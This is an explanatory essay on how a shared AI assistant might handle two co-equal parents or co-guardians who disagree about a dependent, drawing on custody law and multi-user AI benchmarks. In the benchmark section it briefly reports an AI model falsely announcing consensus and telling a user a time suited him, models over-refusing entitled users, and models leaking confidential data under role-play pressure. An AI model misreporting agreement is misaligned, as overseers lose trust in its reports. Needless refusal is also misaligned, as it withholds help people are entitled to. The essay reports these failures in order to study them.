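# How an AI assistant should act when two people with equal authority disagree about someone in their care

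## The problem: one assistant, two principals and a dependent

A shared assistant is an AI system that takes instructions from two or more people and can act for each of them, for example by booking appointments, filling in forms and keeping a calendar. A problem arises when two of those people have an equal right to decide something about a child or adult in their care and give the assistant opposite instructions. Courts and family professionals have long experience with such disagreements. Research on AI systems that serve several users is much newer, and more of it concerns offices than homes.

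Ana and Ben are separated and have equal authority over their daughter Mia, who is 9. They share an assistant that has access to Mia's calendar, her school's parent portal and the booking system at her clinic. This week they disagree about three things:

- Mia has a swimming class on Saturdays. Ana wants the assistant to move it to a weekday. Ben wants it left where it is.
- A school transfer form is due on Friday. Ben has told the assistant to submit it, and Ana has told it not to.
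- Ana wants the assistant to book a vaccination appointment for Mia. Ben has told it not to.

The assistant could carry out any of these instructions in a few seconds, and both parents have an equal right to give them, but the stakes vary widely. A change to a swimming class can be reversed the following week. Mia may lose a place at a school because of a missed deadline, and nobody can undo a vaccination, or an illness that a vaccination would have prevented.

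In a second, harder case, Carla and Dev are guardians of their father Otto, who has dementia. Their shared assistant handles his appointments and his correspondence with care providers. A care home has offered Otto a room. Carla tells the assistant to accept it, but Dev tells it to decline because he thinks Otto could stay at home with more help.

Both cases are invented, but the technology in them is ordinary. Amazon advertises that its home assistant, Alexa+, can add details from emails and school flyers to a calendar. According to Stanford CodeX's *BestInterest*, an entry in an index of legal technology companies, one company sells a subscription app marketed as using AI to make co-parenting peaceful. Axios' *AI moves into family life* (2026) reports that 81% of parents in a Lurie Children's Hospital survey had used AI to help with parenting tasks. In the same article, Daniel Zhang of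 Stanford's institute for human-centered AI argues that such a system often affects the whole family, even if only one member chose to use it. None of this shows how many separated couples share one assistant, and the number may still be small.

### Who is who

The word *principal* comes from economics and law, where it means the person on whose behalf an agent acts. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 58 studies, uses it for a user whose objectives, instructions, authority or resources an assistant should represent or act on. Ana and Ben are both principals, and they are co-equal because neither has authority over the other on the matters in dispute.

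Mia is the *dependent*. A dependent is the third person, either a child or an adult under guardianship, whom the decision affects. The word fits better here than Chen and colleagues' broader term "non-user", which means anyone whom an assistant affects but who does not operate it. That includes a stranger whose voice a microphone happens to pick up as well as a child whose schooling is at stake. Mia might chat with the assistant every day and still be the dependent when her parents argue about her vaccination.

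Ana and Ben have equal authority because they share joint legal custody. Definitions vary by state, and Iowa's is clear. The Iowa Legislature's *Dissolution of Marriage and Domestic Relations*, the state's chapter on divorce, gives both parents with joint legal custody rights and responsibilities toward the child, and neither parent's rights are superior. They participate equally in decisions about the child's legal status, medical care, education, extracurricular activities and religious instruction. That text dates from 2017, and FindLaw lists the same wording as current in January 2024.

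In Iowa, physical care means the right and responsibility to maintain a home for the child and provide routine care. Parents can share legal custody without sharing physical care, and WomensLaw's *What is custody?*, a plain-language guide, says that joint legal custody does not necessarily mean equal time with each parent. Mia could sleep at Ana's six nights out of seven and Ben's view on the vaccination would still count as much as Ana's. An assistant could easily get this wrong, because the parent at home with the child probably sends more messages, makes more of the bookings and knows the swimming teacher's name, and so looks from the data alone like the one in charge.

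The transfer form is clearly an education decision and the vaccination a medical one, so joint legal custody covers both. The swimming class is harder to classify, because whether Mia swims at all is a decision about extracurricular activities, but which day she swims looks a lot like routine care.

The relevant arrangement for Otto is guardianship. The National Center on Elder Abuse's *Anatomy of a Guardianship* defines this as a court appointing someone to make personal decisions, property decisions or both for a person it finds unable to make them, and notes that terms and procedures vary by state. The Uniform Law Commission (2017), which drafts model statutes for American states, calls the person who decides about care and well-being a *guardian* and the one who manages property a *conservator*. According to the Department of Justice's *Guardianship Overview*, guardians of the person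 choose medical treatment and decide who visits and where the person lives, so where Otto lives is a decision for a guardian in this sense.

Co-guardians are two or more people a court has appointed to make decisions for the same person. According to Justia's *2023 Maine Revised Statutes* (2023), a Maine court may add a co-guardian at any time, to serve immediately or when a designated event occurs. So Carla could have looked after Otto's affairs alone for years before Dev joined her.

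Unlike Mia, Otto has an adult life behind him, with preferences that people can remember or look up, and he may still have the right to make some decisions. The Department of Justice says that a diagnosis of dementia does not by itself mean that someone needs a guardian, that guardianship should be a last resort because it takes away legal rights, and that a court can grant a limited guardianship covering only the powers it names. So an assistant that works for Carla and Dev could face a question that neither of them has the authority to decide, because Otto kept that right.

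Family law adds one more role, the parenting coordinator, whose job is closer than any other in the legal system to what Ana and Ben might want from an AI assistant. A parenting coordinator is a professional who helps parents in high conflict carry out their parenting plan, the agreed or court-ordered arrangement for raising the child after a separation. If authorized, the coordinator also decides limited disputes. Courts adopted the practice to manage parental conflict that put children at risk of behavioral and emotional problems. According to *Parenting Coordination Law in the U.S. and Canada*, a review of the legal basis for the practice, almost every jurisdiction in the two countries now uses coordinators in some form, including places with no statute or formal rule on the subject.

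### Why neither rank nor compromise settles it

Most conflicts between the users of one assistant are easier than this. The clearest way to see why is to write the problem down, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, did for AI assistants with several principals. For two users, A and B, their formula comes to this: out of the actions that the rules permit, choose the action *a* that makes

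w_A · U_A(*a*) + w_B · U_B(*a*)

as large as possible. U_A(*a*) measures how well the action serves user A, including A's privacy and preferences. The weight w_A is A's priority, which somebody outside the conversation has to set. The permitted actions are those that respect two kinds of hard rule, one about whose request takes precedence and one about who may see which information.

In one of the tests that Yang and colleagues built, the users have different ranks. A chief executive tells the assistant to halt development of a new AI model and draft a company-wide announcement, while an engineer tells it to carry on with development and post updates to a personal blog. The precedence rule forbids any action that satisfies the engineer by making the outcome worse for the chief executive, so the assistant must set aside the engineer's request without weighing it against the chief executive's.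 Current models do not apply even this rule reliably, but the test has a right answer that a grader can check.

Another of their tests gives every user equal weight. Several people with different free hours want to schedule a meeting, and the assistant has to find a time that works for everyone who must attend. The conflict is about the users' own affairs. If one of them accepts four o'clock when they would have preferred three, the person who gives way is also the person inconvenienced.

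Ana and Ben also have equal weights, and the formula can't settle their disagreement about the vaccination. If booking it scores 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and not booking it scores 0 for Ana and 1 for Ben, the weighted total is the same either way.

If the scores could vary so that the parent who cares more about the question wins, the assistant would have to judge how much Ana cares from her messages alone. The parent who writes more forcefully would score higher, and both parents would soon learn this. Yang and colleagues make the related point that models with no explicit rule for settling conflicts may end up favoring whoever words a request more assertively.

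A worse gap is that the sum leaves out Mia. It includes only users, so what the vaccination would do for her counts only through what her parents report. A third term could be added for Mia's welfare, but someone would have to set its value, which is exactly what Ana and Ben disagree about.

Compromise has the same problem. A vaccination is either booked or not, so Ana and Ben could compromise only by swapping across disputes, with Ana getting the vaccination and Ben getting the school transfer. This would be sensible and probably generous between two colleagues trading meeting slots, but the parents would be trading with Mia's health and schooling. If the transfer were bad for her, a swap that was fair to both parents would still leave her at the wrong school. Otto's case does allow a direct compromise, since he could spend half of each week in the care home and half at his own house. That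 would treat Carla and Dev equally, but it might well be harder on a man with dementia than living in either place full time.

Yang and colleagues do not recommend fixed ranks for real use. They call the hierarchy in their tests a parameter of the benchmark, and argue that authority in practice should come from explicit policy that people can audit, based on things like ownership, delegation and consent. In an office, following that advice will usually produce an answer. But Ana and Ben's explicit policy is a custody order under which neither outranks the other. An assistant that followed the advice would still face the impasse, meaning a disagreement that remains after the principals have tried to settle it.

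Researchers have paid this situation little attention. Of the 118 distinct risks that Chen and colleagues extracted from the studies they reviewed, 31 arose in enterprises and organizations, 7 in healthcare and care, and 6 in households and families. These counts reflect what researchers chose to write about and are weak evidence of how often things go wrong in real homes. Among the remedies that someone has built and tried, Chen and colleagues list systems that rank instructions by the authority of the person who gave them, but this doesn't help when two people have equal authority. For conflicts among several principals more generally, they found proposals to borrow from the mathematics of voting and mechanism design, which they list under future work.

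### Three ways to respond

Suppose that by Thursday evening Ana and Ben have talked and still disagree about the transfer form. The assistant could follow a default rule, which determines what happens when the principals have not agreed on anything else. If the rule gives Ben the final say on schooling, the assistant submits the form. It could escalate, which means passing the dispute to a person or body with authority to settle it, such as a court or a parenting coordinator with the right mandate. Or it could abstain, which means carrying out neither instruction and leaving things as they are. Abstention favors Ana even though it may seem neutral, because on Friday night it gives her everything she asked for.

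*An Algebraic Exposition of the Theory of Dyadic Morality* (2026), which puts a psychological theory of moral judgment into algebraic notation, supports escalation. It covers a conflict structured like Mia's case, in which two stakeholders demand opposite actions from one AI agent toward the same third party. It proposes adding a decision step, such as a human review or an escalation protocol, to handle the conflicting demands so that the AI doesn't have to resolve them alone. This is reasonable, but it assumes that a reviewer exists, has the authority to decide, and will answer before Friday.

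A real design will probably combine the three. For example, an assistant might abstain while a coordinator considers the dispute, then apply a default rule if the coordinator doesn't answer in time.

### Where the comparison with the law is weak

Custody and guardianship law is worth borrowing from because it addresses whose consent is enough and what to do when two people with equal rights cannot agree. It is a poorer guide to what the assistant itself may do.

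A judge who orders Mia's vaccination exercises public authority. The order binds Ben, and the law gives him ways to challenge it. A parenting coordinator's authority also comes from outside the family, through courts, statutes and rules. The assistant has no such authority. It is a tool of the two people in dispute, with only the access Ana and Ben gave it, and either of them can act without it. If it sides with Ana and books the appointment, Ben can phone the clinic and try to cancel, and if it sides with Ben, Ana can book by phone herself. A judge's ruling is meant to end the dispute, whereas the assistant's choice mostly determines which parent has to phone the clinic. That is a much smaller power, but it matters when time is short, such as at 4:55 on a Friday, when the finished form is in the assistant's drafts and the parent who wants to send it has never logged in to the school portal.

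Before a court appoints a guardian for Otto, it also has to determine, from medical, psychological and other evidence, whether he meets the legal definition of incapacity. Afterwards, as the Department of Justice explains, it can monitor Carla and Dev, and if one of them abuses the role, it can remove or sanction that guardian or refer the case for prosecution. The assistant has a calendar, an inbox and two conflicting accounts from interested parties. It cannot order an examination of Otto, and no court supervises it. Carla and Dev are both customers of the company that sells the assistant, and that company has no public mandate over their father.

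The comparison with judges also fails in the other direction, because an assistant can fill in the forms itself, which judges don't do. The law developed when a parent who wanted to act alone had to do so in person, perhaps by driving to the clinic or handing a form to a school secretary, and the nurse or secretary might ask what the other parent thought. An assistant that completes the booking in seconds removes those steps, and with them some of the chances for an outsider to notice the dispute. So a legal rule that works tolerably between two people may work worse once both can act through the same fast software.

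## What current AI systems do when their users conflict

Ana and Ben's assistant would run on a chat model, and developers have designed chat models for conversation with one person. Every message the model receives carries a label for its source, usually *system* (standing instructions), *user* (the person asking) or *assistant* (the model's own replies). Ana and Ben are both users, so their messages carry the same label.

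Yang and colleagues trace this to training. In one stage, instruction tuning, a model learns from example conversations between an assistant and a single user. In another, developers collect people's preferences between replies and typically reduce them to one score for how good a reply is. A reply that Ana would love and Ben would hate still gets a single score, which can't show that the two want different things.

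None of the interfaces that Yang and colleagues tested had separate labels for separate people, so the researchers wrote the names into the message text. An application that serves two people through such an interface has to do the same. In Mia's case, the model would receive one user message containing Ana's request to book the vaccination and Ben's request not to. The model can read the names, but if Ana typed a line that began with Ben's name, the message label wouldn't show that she wrote it, so the application would have to catch it.

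Giving each parent a private chat avoids the merging, but the model answering Ben may then not have Ana's instruction unless the application passes it along.

### The last instruction wins

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, contains the clearest published rule for conflicting instructions. It ranks instructions in a chain of command, from highest to lowest: root rules, which OpenAI fixes for every conversation; OpenAI's system-level rules; instructions from the developer who built the application; the user's instructions; and guidelines, which context alone can override. A higher level overrides a lower one. Within a level, the model should disregard an instruction that conflicts with "a later instruction at the same authority".

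Following the latest instruction makes sense when there is only one user. Someone who asks for a table at seven and then writes "make it eight" has changed their mind. But when Ben gives an instruction and Ana then gives a conflicting one, they disagree, and neither of them has changed their mind.

If the assistant applies the rule literally, Ana can move the swimming class on Monday, Ben can move it back on Tuesday, and the class stays wherever the last parent to write put it. The school transfer form is different because the assistant can't easily withdraw it once the school has it. If the assistant holds the form until Friday's deadline, the last parent to write before then wins. If it acts on each instruction as it arrives, Ben can win by writing first, before Ana knows there is anything to object to. Either way the outcome depends on timing, so parents who work this out have a reason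 to wait until the last minute or to act before the other one hears about it, and neither habit is good for Mia.

OpenAI wrote the rule with one user in mind, and a capable model might not apply it so mechanically. The same document tells the model to consider the intent behind instructions, ask clarifying questions where appropriate and take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe related principles, added in September 2025, that tell the assistant to prefer reversible approaches and act only within limits agreed with the user. A model following all this might well stop before booking a vaccination that one named parent has asked for and another has forbidden. But "the user" is singular throughout, and it's unclear whose agreement counts when there are two. If the assistant asks the parents for clarification, they will give clear but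 contradictory answers.

The rule about later instructions comes from the October 27, 2025 edition, which OpenAI has since revised. The release notes list updates in December 2025 and August 2026 but no change to the rule. The October 29, 2026 edition is a larger rewrite, and OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes it as reorganized around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), it includes an updated chain of command and a new subsection on using conversations, memories and other context to understand what people intend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two texts and found them "philosophically and practically similar". The rule has probably survived in substance, but a designer should check the current wording before relying on it.

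Of the five values, faithfulness to human intent doesn't help much when two people with equal authority want opposite things. Care at least gives Mia's interests a place in the guidance, since Newsroom America describes it as including attention to the circumstances of those affected. But it doesn't settle which parent is right about those interests.

The 2025 rule settles conflicts between two user instructions by the order of the messages, so strictly speaking there are no ties. When two root-level principles conflict, OpenAI instead tells the model to default to inaction.

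Developer instructions outrank user instructions in the chain of command, so the company that sells the family assistant could work around the problem by setting a rule at the developer level. For example, it could require both parents to confirm any medical or school instruction before it takes effect. Neither parent could then override the rule by writing last. The company would still have to choose the rule, and the application would have to give the model reliable information about which parent is writing.

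Anthropic's constitution, the company's published account of how its Claude models should behave, deals with several users more directly. The business that deploys Claude in a product can tell it how to prioritize users and what authority each has, and a user may have authority in some areas and not in others. Anthropic's example is one person in charge of a project's design and another in charge of allocating resources. Dividing authority by area doesn't settle Ana and Ben's disagreement, because their custody order gives them an equal say in both medical decisions and schooling. It would work if the order gave medical decisions to Ana and schooling to Ben.

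### Settings in family products

Products for groups and families add their own settings, which mostly deal with people who have different levels of authority. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a group chat with an AI model may include administrators, moderators and ordinary members, all of whom the model conventionally treats as one kind of user. Ranking people by those roles would be reasonable for a hobby club, but for Ana and Ben it could mean that the parent who created the chat outranks the other, which no court ordered. Any setting that gives special powers to the account's owner or to whoever pays for the subscription carries the same risk.

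Parental controls and rules for teenagers address a different relationship, between an adult and a minor. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) introduces principles for users aged 13 to 17. According to the summary in the company's release notes, the assistant should encourage teenagers to involve parents, guardians and other trusted adults when there are credible risks. This principle doesn't cover which parent to follow when the two disagree, and Mia, at 9, is below the age range.

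A household assistant could handle disputes between adults through its ordinary settings, for example by requiring a second approval for some actions. General rules for model behavior won't show whether a particular product does this, so anyone assessing one would need to check who can approve a request, who can cancel it, and whether the other adult is notified before the assistant acts.

### What Muses-Bench measured

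Yang and colleagues built a benchmark called Muses-Bench to test how well models serve several users, and ran 26 models on it. Each of its three scenarios is a special case of their weighted-sum formula, with the weights and permitted actions fixed in advance. The researchers were testing whether models comply with an explicit policy, and left the general problem of combining conflicting preferences to future work.

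The first scenario tests instruction following. Simulated employees have authority levels from 1 for an intern to 9 or 10 for top executives. The model must follow every instruction it can and, when instructions conflict, give priority to the higher authority. One set of 304 cases tests selection, or whether the model accepts the right requests. The score falls when it accepts a request it should refuse or refuses one it should accept. A second set of 1,298 cases tests execution, using requirements a program can check, such as keeping a report under 100 words.

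The best models were good at selection, with Gemini 3 Pro scoring 97.3 out of 100. Even strong models carried out instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6-Sol's execution accuracy fell from 94.2% when the requests were compatible to 86.8% when they conflicted, and Qwen3.5-397B's fell from 92.4% to 82.0%. GLM-5.3's fell only from 94.2% to 91.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model, dropped from 86% to 62%.

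A ranking settles all of these conflicts. The prompt gives no rule for two users of equal authority who contradict each other, so a model could get a perfect score without being able to handle the disagreement between Ana and Ben.

In a control experiment that is more relevant to families than the headline scores, Yang and colleagues reversed the usual link between job titles and authority, giving the most junior title the most authority. The prompt stated that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models tested did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 6.7 points lower, which suggests that it relied partly on assumptions about who is normally in charge. A model could make similar assumptions about a family, such as that mothers make the decisions about doctors, and testing for this bias would require cases designed for it.

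In the second scenario, the assistant controls access to confidential information, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people allowed to see it. People not on the list also ask for it, and in some versions they falsely claim permission, apply pressure or role-play. The privacy score measures how many unauthorized users the assistant refused, and the utility score measures how many authorized users got what they asked for.

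Models tended to protect privacy less well as a conversation went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but only 60.4 for utility, so it protected secrets partly by refusing people who were entitled to the information. Both failures would matter in a separated family. Ana might tell the assistant something in confidence, and Ben might then try to get it to reveal this over months of ordinary use, far longer than ten rounds. An assistant that refuses too readily might withhold the time of Mia's clinic appointment from a parent who is entitled to know it.

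The third scenario is the scheduling task. In half of its 216 cases, everyone gives their availability at the start, and in the other half the assistant has to ask for some of it. GLM-5.3 did best, finding a valid meeting time in 80.1% of cases (85.2% with full information and 75.0% with partial information).

In another control, one organizer spoke for all the participants, with the same calendars and constraints. Success rose by 15 to 32 points for all four models tested. Most of the difficulty therefore came from keeping track of several people who each spoke for themselves, rather than from the scheduling itself.

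Llama-3-70B, a much older model, announced a consensus on Wednesday at 10:30 after a participant called Rupert had told it that system maintenance made that time impossible. It even told Rupert that the time worked for him too. A similar failure with Ana and Ben would be to book the vaccination and record that both parents agreed.

The table gives the main scores, out of 100, of the four models with the highest averages in the tests by Yang and colleagues.

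| Model | Selecting requests | Carrying them out | Privacy | Utility | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

The scheduling task comes closest to Ana and Ben's situation because it gives users equal weight. But their disagreement about the vaccination has no equivalent of a free time slot that suits both people, so even a model that was perfect at scheduling would be no better at handling it.

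Clearer instructions have had mixed results. Yang and colleagues tried adding a register of each user's verified identity, role and authority, together with an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts. Execution accuracy rose by 7.3 points for Qwen3-30B and fell by 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, with no clear change for the other two models they tested. They also tried removing lower-ranked users' requests before the model saw them. This raised GPT-4o-mini's score by 15.3 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, possibly because the deleted requests contained useful context. This method can't resolve a conflict between users with equal authority, because neither request ranks lower. The mixed results for the register also suggest that a company can't put a custody order into the prompt and assume the model will follow it.

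The scenarios are synthetic and set in offices, and simulated users played the other people in the privacy and scheduling tests. Human raters found a sample of 60 of those cases mostly realistic, but their ratings are little evidence of how separated parents talk to each other. The scores will soon be out of date, since the newest models in the table are from mid-2026, but higher scores on these tasks would still not show how models handle situations the tasks leave out.

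### Ranks, counterparties and separate agents

Three other works from 2026 study assistants that face competing demands, and each begins from an assumption that doesn't hold for Ana and Ben.

Zhang and colleagues assume that every instruction has a rank. They argue that a typical chain of command has too few levels for AI agents that take instructions from many sources, and propose attaching a number to each instruction to allow as many levels as needed. Their benchmark has 853 tasks with up to 12 levels. To pass a task, a model must satisfy every instruction that wins its conflict, and in the coding tasks the program must also work. The best models they tested passed fewer than half of the tasks.

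The benchmark's main prompt format includes the same rule as OpenAI's: when two instructions have the same number, the model should follow the one that appears later in the prompt. The benchmark never tests this rule, because its conflicting instructions always have different numbers. The paper also assumes that someone other than the end users assigns the ranks, typically through rules set by the developer. Under a joint custody order, the developer would have to give both parents the same number, and the model would then follow whichever parent's instruction came later in the prompt.

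*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) assumes that the assistant has one principal, the person it acts for. Its benchmark, PrincipalBench, has 75 multi-turn tasks in which an agent acts for its principal while talking to someone whose interests may conflict with the principal's. In one example the agent is selling a used car, and the buyer tries to find out the lowest price the seller would accept. The agent fails if it reveals the figure or gives in to pressure. It also fails if it refuses reasonable requests from the seller, such as summarizing the seller's own notes.

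Of the 13 models Li and Shi tested, nine behaved harmfully in at most about 20% of trials. Three did so in more than half, almost always by refusing too much, and one was in between. Li and Shi argue that an agent with a principal to protect shouldn't habitually help whoever is currently talking. That habit is also wrong for a shared assistant, which would help Ana in Ana's chat and Ben in Ben's. But their remedy, loyalty to the principal against the counterparty, doesn't suit a shared assistant. If the assistant treated Ben as the counterparty whenever Ana was writing, it would hide things from him and resist his requests, although he is equally its principal. A few of the tasks are closer to the family case because they test whether an agent in a role such as mediator keeps third parties' confidences. However, these tasks test what the agent reveals and don't require it to decide between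 two people it serves equally.

Qian, Fang and Li (2026), in *MPAC*, come closest to addressing principals with equal authority. They consider two or more people who each have an AI agent and have no authority over the others' agents. Their examples include engineers editing the same code and family members planning a five-day trip, where one wants to camp and another wants a boutique hotel. They argue that nobody in such a group can settle a disagreement by giving an order, so the principals must reach agreement, follow an arbitration policy they accepted beforehand, or defer to an arbiter they have all accepted.

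MPAC is a set of rules for the messages that the agents exchange. Each agent announces its plans before acting, and a coordinating program checks the plans for overlap. When two plans conflict, the coordinator sends a report naming the participants involved, who can accept or dispute it and can escalate it to an arbiter. If the conflict isn't resolved in time, the coordinator blocks new changes to the disputed item.

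The people setting up a session also choose when actions take effect. They can let an agent act first and report afterwards, in which case a conflict discovered later may require another action to compensate. Or they can require the coordinator to authorize each action before it happens. Acting first might be tolerable for a swimming class, but only prior authorization makes sense for a vaccination.

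Qian and colleagues built working versions of the protocol and ran demonstrations with Claude models, including the family trip. In a code review task with three agents, the protocol cut coordination time to about 3 seconds, from about 69 when a human passed the work from one agent to the next. This is evidence that the protocol saves waiting time, but it doesn't show whether people would consider the results fair or whether a child affected by them would be better off.

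This design would replace the assistant Ana and Ben share now with one assistant for each of them and a coordinator. Their messages wouldn't have to be merged into one stream, and Ben couldn't win simply by writing last. The coordinator would need a policy, written before the dispute, that lists who owns each item and who may resolve a conflict over it. For Mia's transfer form, the policy would have to name both parents as owners, and someone would still have to decide whether either parent can submit the form alone or both must submit it together.

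## Establishing who may decide: either principal alone, or both together

Whether Ben can submit Mia's transfer form without Ana depends on what authority each parent has over that decision. The assistant can't tell from their messages, because both parents will write as if they are entitled to decide. Whoever sets up the assistant has to ask for the documents that give each parent authority and record what those documents cover.

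### What to ask for

Ana and Ben should supply their custody order and their parenting plan, because proof that they are Mia's parents isn't enough. In England and Wales, the legal authority to make decisions about a child is called *parental responsibility*. An unmarried father whose name is missing from the birth certificate may be a legal parent without having it, as Foster explains in *Parental responsibility in England and Wales* (2023). A grandparent with a special guardianship order has it without being a legal parent. More than two people can hold it for the same child. A sign-up form that only asked "Are you Mia's parent?" could accept someone with no authority and reject someone who has it.

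Carla and Dev should supply the court order that appointed them and their letters of guardianship, the document a US court issues as proof of a guardian's authority. An appointment alone may not be enough. Under the Washington State Legislature's *RCW 11.130.050 Co-guardian—Co-conservator* (2023), a co-guardian can act only after complying with a separate section of the code, and under the Maine Legislature's *§5-110. Coguardian; coconservator*, only after filing an acceptance of the appointment. If the court appointed Dev to serve only once Carla falls ill, then until that happens he is Otto's son and has no say as a guardian. He and Carla would not be co-equal principals, even if they had set up the account that way. The Utah Judiciary's *Resolving Conflicts with Family Members and Others* advises a guardian whose relatives keep arguing to be clear that the court appointed the guardian,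 who is legally in charge.

Orders also go out of date when families return to court. The assistant should store the date of each order, show both principals how it interprets the order, and ask both whether a later one exists. Protective orders are an exception, because revealing what the assistant knows to the restrained person could put someone at risk.

When one principal claims a change in authority that the assistant can't check, a sensible policy would depend on whom the claim benefits. If Ben writes that Ana now makes the medical decisions, the assistant can usually accept this straight away, since he is giving up power. If he writes that a judge gave him those decisions last week, the assistant should keep to the last confirmed record until he produces the court order or Ana confirms the change. If there is no confirmed record, it should require both parents' agreement for anything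 hard to undo.

This policy will sometimes delay a parent who is telling the truth. That seems tolerable, because Ben can take a genuine order to the clinic himself. If the assistant wrongly believed him, it would help him override Ana based on one message.

### Why a list of names isn't enough

A court can change part of a parent's authority and leave the rest alone, so a record that only lists Ana and Ben as equals could become wrong after one hearing. *What is parental responsibility?*, a guide by the law firm Weightmans, gives the example of an order restricting a parent's access to information from schools or doctors. The court can also set how long the restriction lasts. The record therefore needs to list the right to see information separately from the right to decide.

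Each entry must cover no more than the order it records. *Übertragung der Entscheidungsbefugnis nach § 1628 BGB*, stark-familie.info's German guide to court rulings on parental disputes, describes a 2019 Frankfurt ruling on parents who disagreed about a primary school. The court held that a court should give one parent only that decision, not authority over school matters in general. An assistant that stored such a ruling as "Ben decides about school" would wrongly let him decide about the next school too.

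Authority can also depend on the time of year. According to Yano (2026), in *Family Law 2026*, a Japanese court can now divide responsibilities between divorced parents by subject, such as education and medicine, or by time, such as school terms and holidays.

Each entry should list the decision it covers, who has authority over it, whether one of them can act alone, the source document, and the dates the entry applies. For Mia, an entry might cover vaccinations, name Ana and Ben, require both to agree, and cite the custody order. If an assistant finds no entry for a decision, it needs a default rule, and the law offers two opposite ones, either that one person may act alone or that both must agree.

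### Co-guardians must agree, but co-agents can act alone

Under the Uniform Guardianship, Conservatorship, and Other Protective Arrangements Act, a Uniform Law Commission model statute, co-guardians "shall make decisions jointly" unless a court order states otherwise. The same rule applies to co-conservators, who manage property. Washington and Maine have enacted it in nearly identical words.

For Otto, this means Carla can't accept the care home room without Dev, and Dev can't turn it down without Carla, because refusing the room is also a decision about where Otto lives. The assistant should send neither reply until both agree or someone with authority settles the matter.

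The Uniform Power of Attorney Act has the opposite default, letting each co-agent act independently unless the power of attorney says otherwise (section 111). A power of attorney is a document in which one person authorizes others to act for them. In this area of law, the *principal* is the person who signs, so Otto would be the principal and Carla and Dev his co-agents.

The official comment, reproduced in Justia's *2024 Colorado Revised Statutes* (2024), gives two reasons for letting agents act independently. Doing so discourages people from signing separate, overlapping powers of attorney for different agents. It also eases dealings with outsiders who hesitate to accept a document from only one of the agents it names. A bank clerk, for instance, can accept Carla's signature without first tracking down Dev.

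According to the comment, two agents may take inconsistent actions with the signer's property, and once the signer is incapacitated, they may use the document to "vie for control" of both the person and the property. Requiring unanimity would prevent some of this but make the power harder to use, especially if the agents live far apart or think differently. The drafters prefer that people name one agent and a successor. Under the act, an agent who knows that another is breaching their duty must notify the signer and, if the signer is incapacitated, take reasonable steps to protect them.

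Maine has both rules in the same title of its code. If Otto had given Carla and Dev power of attorney over his finances while he was well, the Maine Legislature's *§5-911. Coagents and successor agents* would let Carla pay the care home's deposit without asking Dev. If a court had appointed them co-conservators, she would need his agreement. One plausible reason for the difference is that Otto chose his agents and could have written in a different rule, whereas a court imposes a guardian or conservator on someone who can no longer do so. But the choice of default is debatable. In New Hampshire, co-agents must act jointly unless the document says otherwise, according to Counsel Stack's *New Hampshire Statutes* (2026).

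An assistant therefore can't infer whether either person may decide alone just because two people look after Otto's affairs. It needs to know which state they are in and which document they are acting under.

### When one parent can act alone in England

English law gives parents independent authority, at least on paper. Section 2(7) of the *Children Act 1989* provides that each person with parental responsibility "may act alone and without the other (or others) in meeting that responsibility", except where other legislation requires more than one person's consent.

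Judges have added their own exceptions. In the Court of Appeal's *Re J (Child)* (1999), a Muslim father wanted his five-year-old son circumcised, and the mother, who looked after the boy day to day, objected. The court refused to order the circumcision. It also held that section 2(7) did not allow one parent to arrange it without the other's consent, because the operation was irreversible and of considerable consequence. Dame Elizabeth Butler-Sloss, the senior judge, described "a small group of important decisions" that need either the agreement of everyone with parental responsibility or a court's approval. Her other examples were sterilization and changing a child's surname.

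A 2003 ruling added vaccination to the group. According to 4PB's summary, *Re C (Welfare of Child: Immunisation)*, neither parent has the right to decide alone when they disagree about immunizing a child, despite section 2(7).

Later cases treat who may decide as a separate question from what the right decision is. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *H (a child)* (2022) is the published text of a 2020 judgment about a child in local authority care. The judge held that courts and local authorities can assume the benefits of vaccinating a child under public health guidance outweigh the known side effects, unless there is new scientific evidence, and that expert evidence should usually be necessary only for a child with an unusual medical history. But according to Parklane Plowden's *Specific issue order for vaccination including Covid-19*, a judge in a case between two parents later in 2020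 concluded that a court still had to decide when they disagreed. Even if Ana is very likely to win in court, that doesn't give her, or an assistant that agrees with her, the authority to go ahead.

For other decisions, practice is more complicated than the statute. Foster reports that parents can generally make day-to-day decisions alone but usually need to agree on important ones, such as the choice of school. If they can't agree, either can ask a court to settle the question or forbid a particular step, such as one parent moving the child to another school. Child Law Advice's *Parental responsibility* assigns day-to-day decisions to whichever parent has the child at the time.

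### Everyday and major decisions

German law makes this distinction in section 1687 of the *German Civil Code* (Federal Ministry of Justice translation, 2014). Separated parents with joint custody must agree on matters of substantial significance for the child, but the parent with whom the child usually lives decides everyday matters alone. While the child is staying with the other parent, that parent decides matters of actual care.

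Under the code, everyday decisions are generally those that come up often and have no hard-to-change effects on the child's development. betanet, a German advice site, simplifies this to a rule of thumb that treats quickly reversible decisions as everyday ones and decisions that are very hard or impossible to reverse as major. This is easier to apply, but it can miss lasting effects on the child. Parents could formally reverse a change of school within a month, and the child would still have lost friends.

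The English and German tests could give different results for a decision that is important but reversible, or rare but fairly minor. In *Re J*, the court did not let one parent decide alone because the decision was both important and irreversible. In Germany, one parent can normally make a decision alone only if it is both frequent and easy to alter.

According to the European e-Justice Portal, German parents who live apart must decide jointly whether a planned trip abroad with the child is an everyday matter or an important one, but parents who disagree about the trip may well disagree about that too. If the assistant classifies each decision during an argument, it will in effect be deciding which parent wins, so it should use categories that both parents have seen beforehand.

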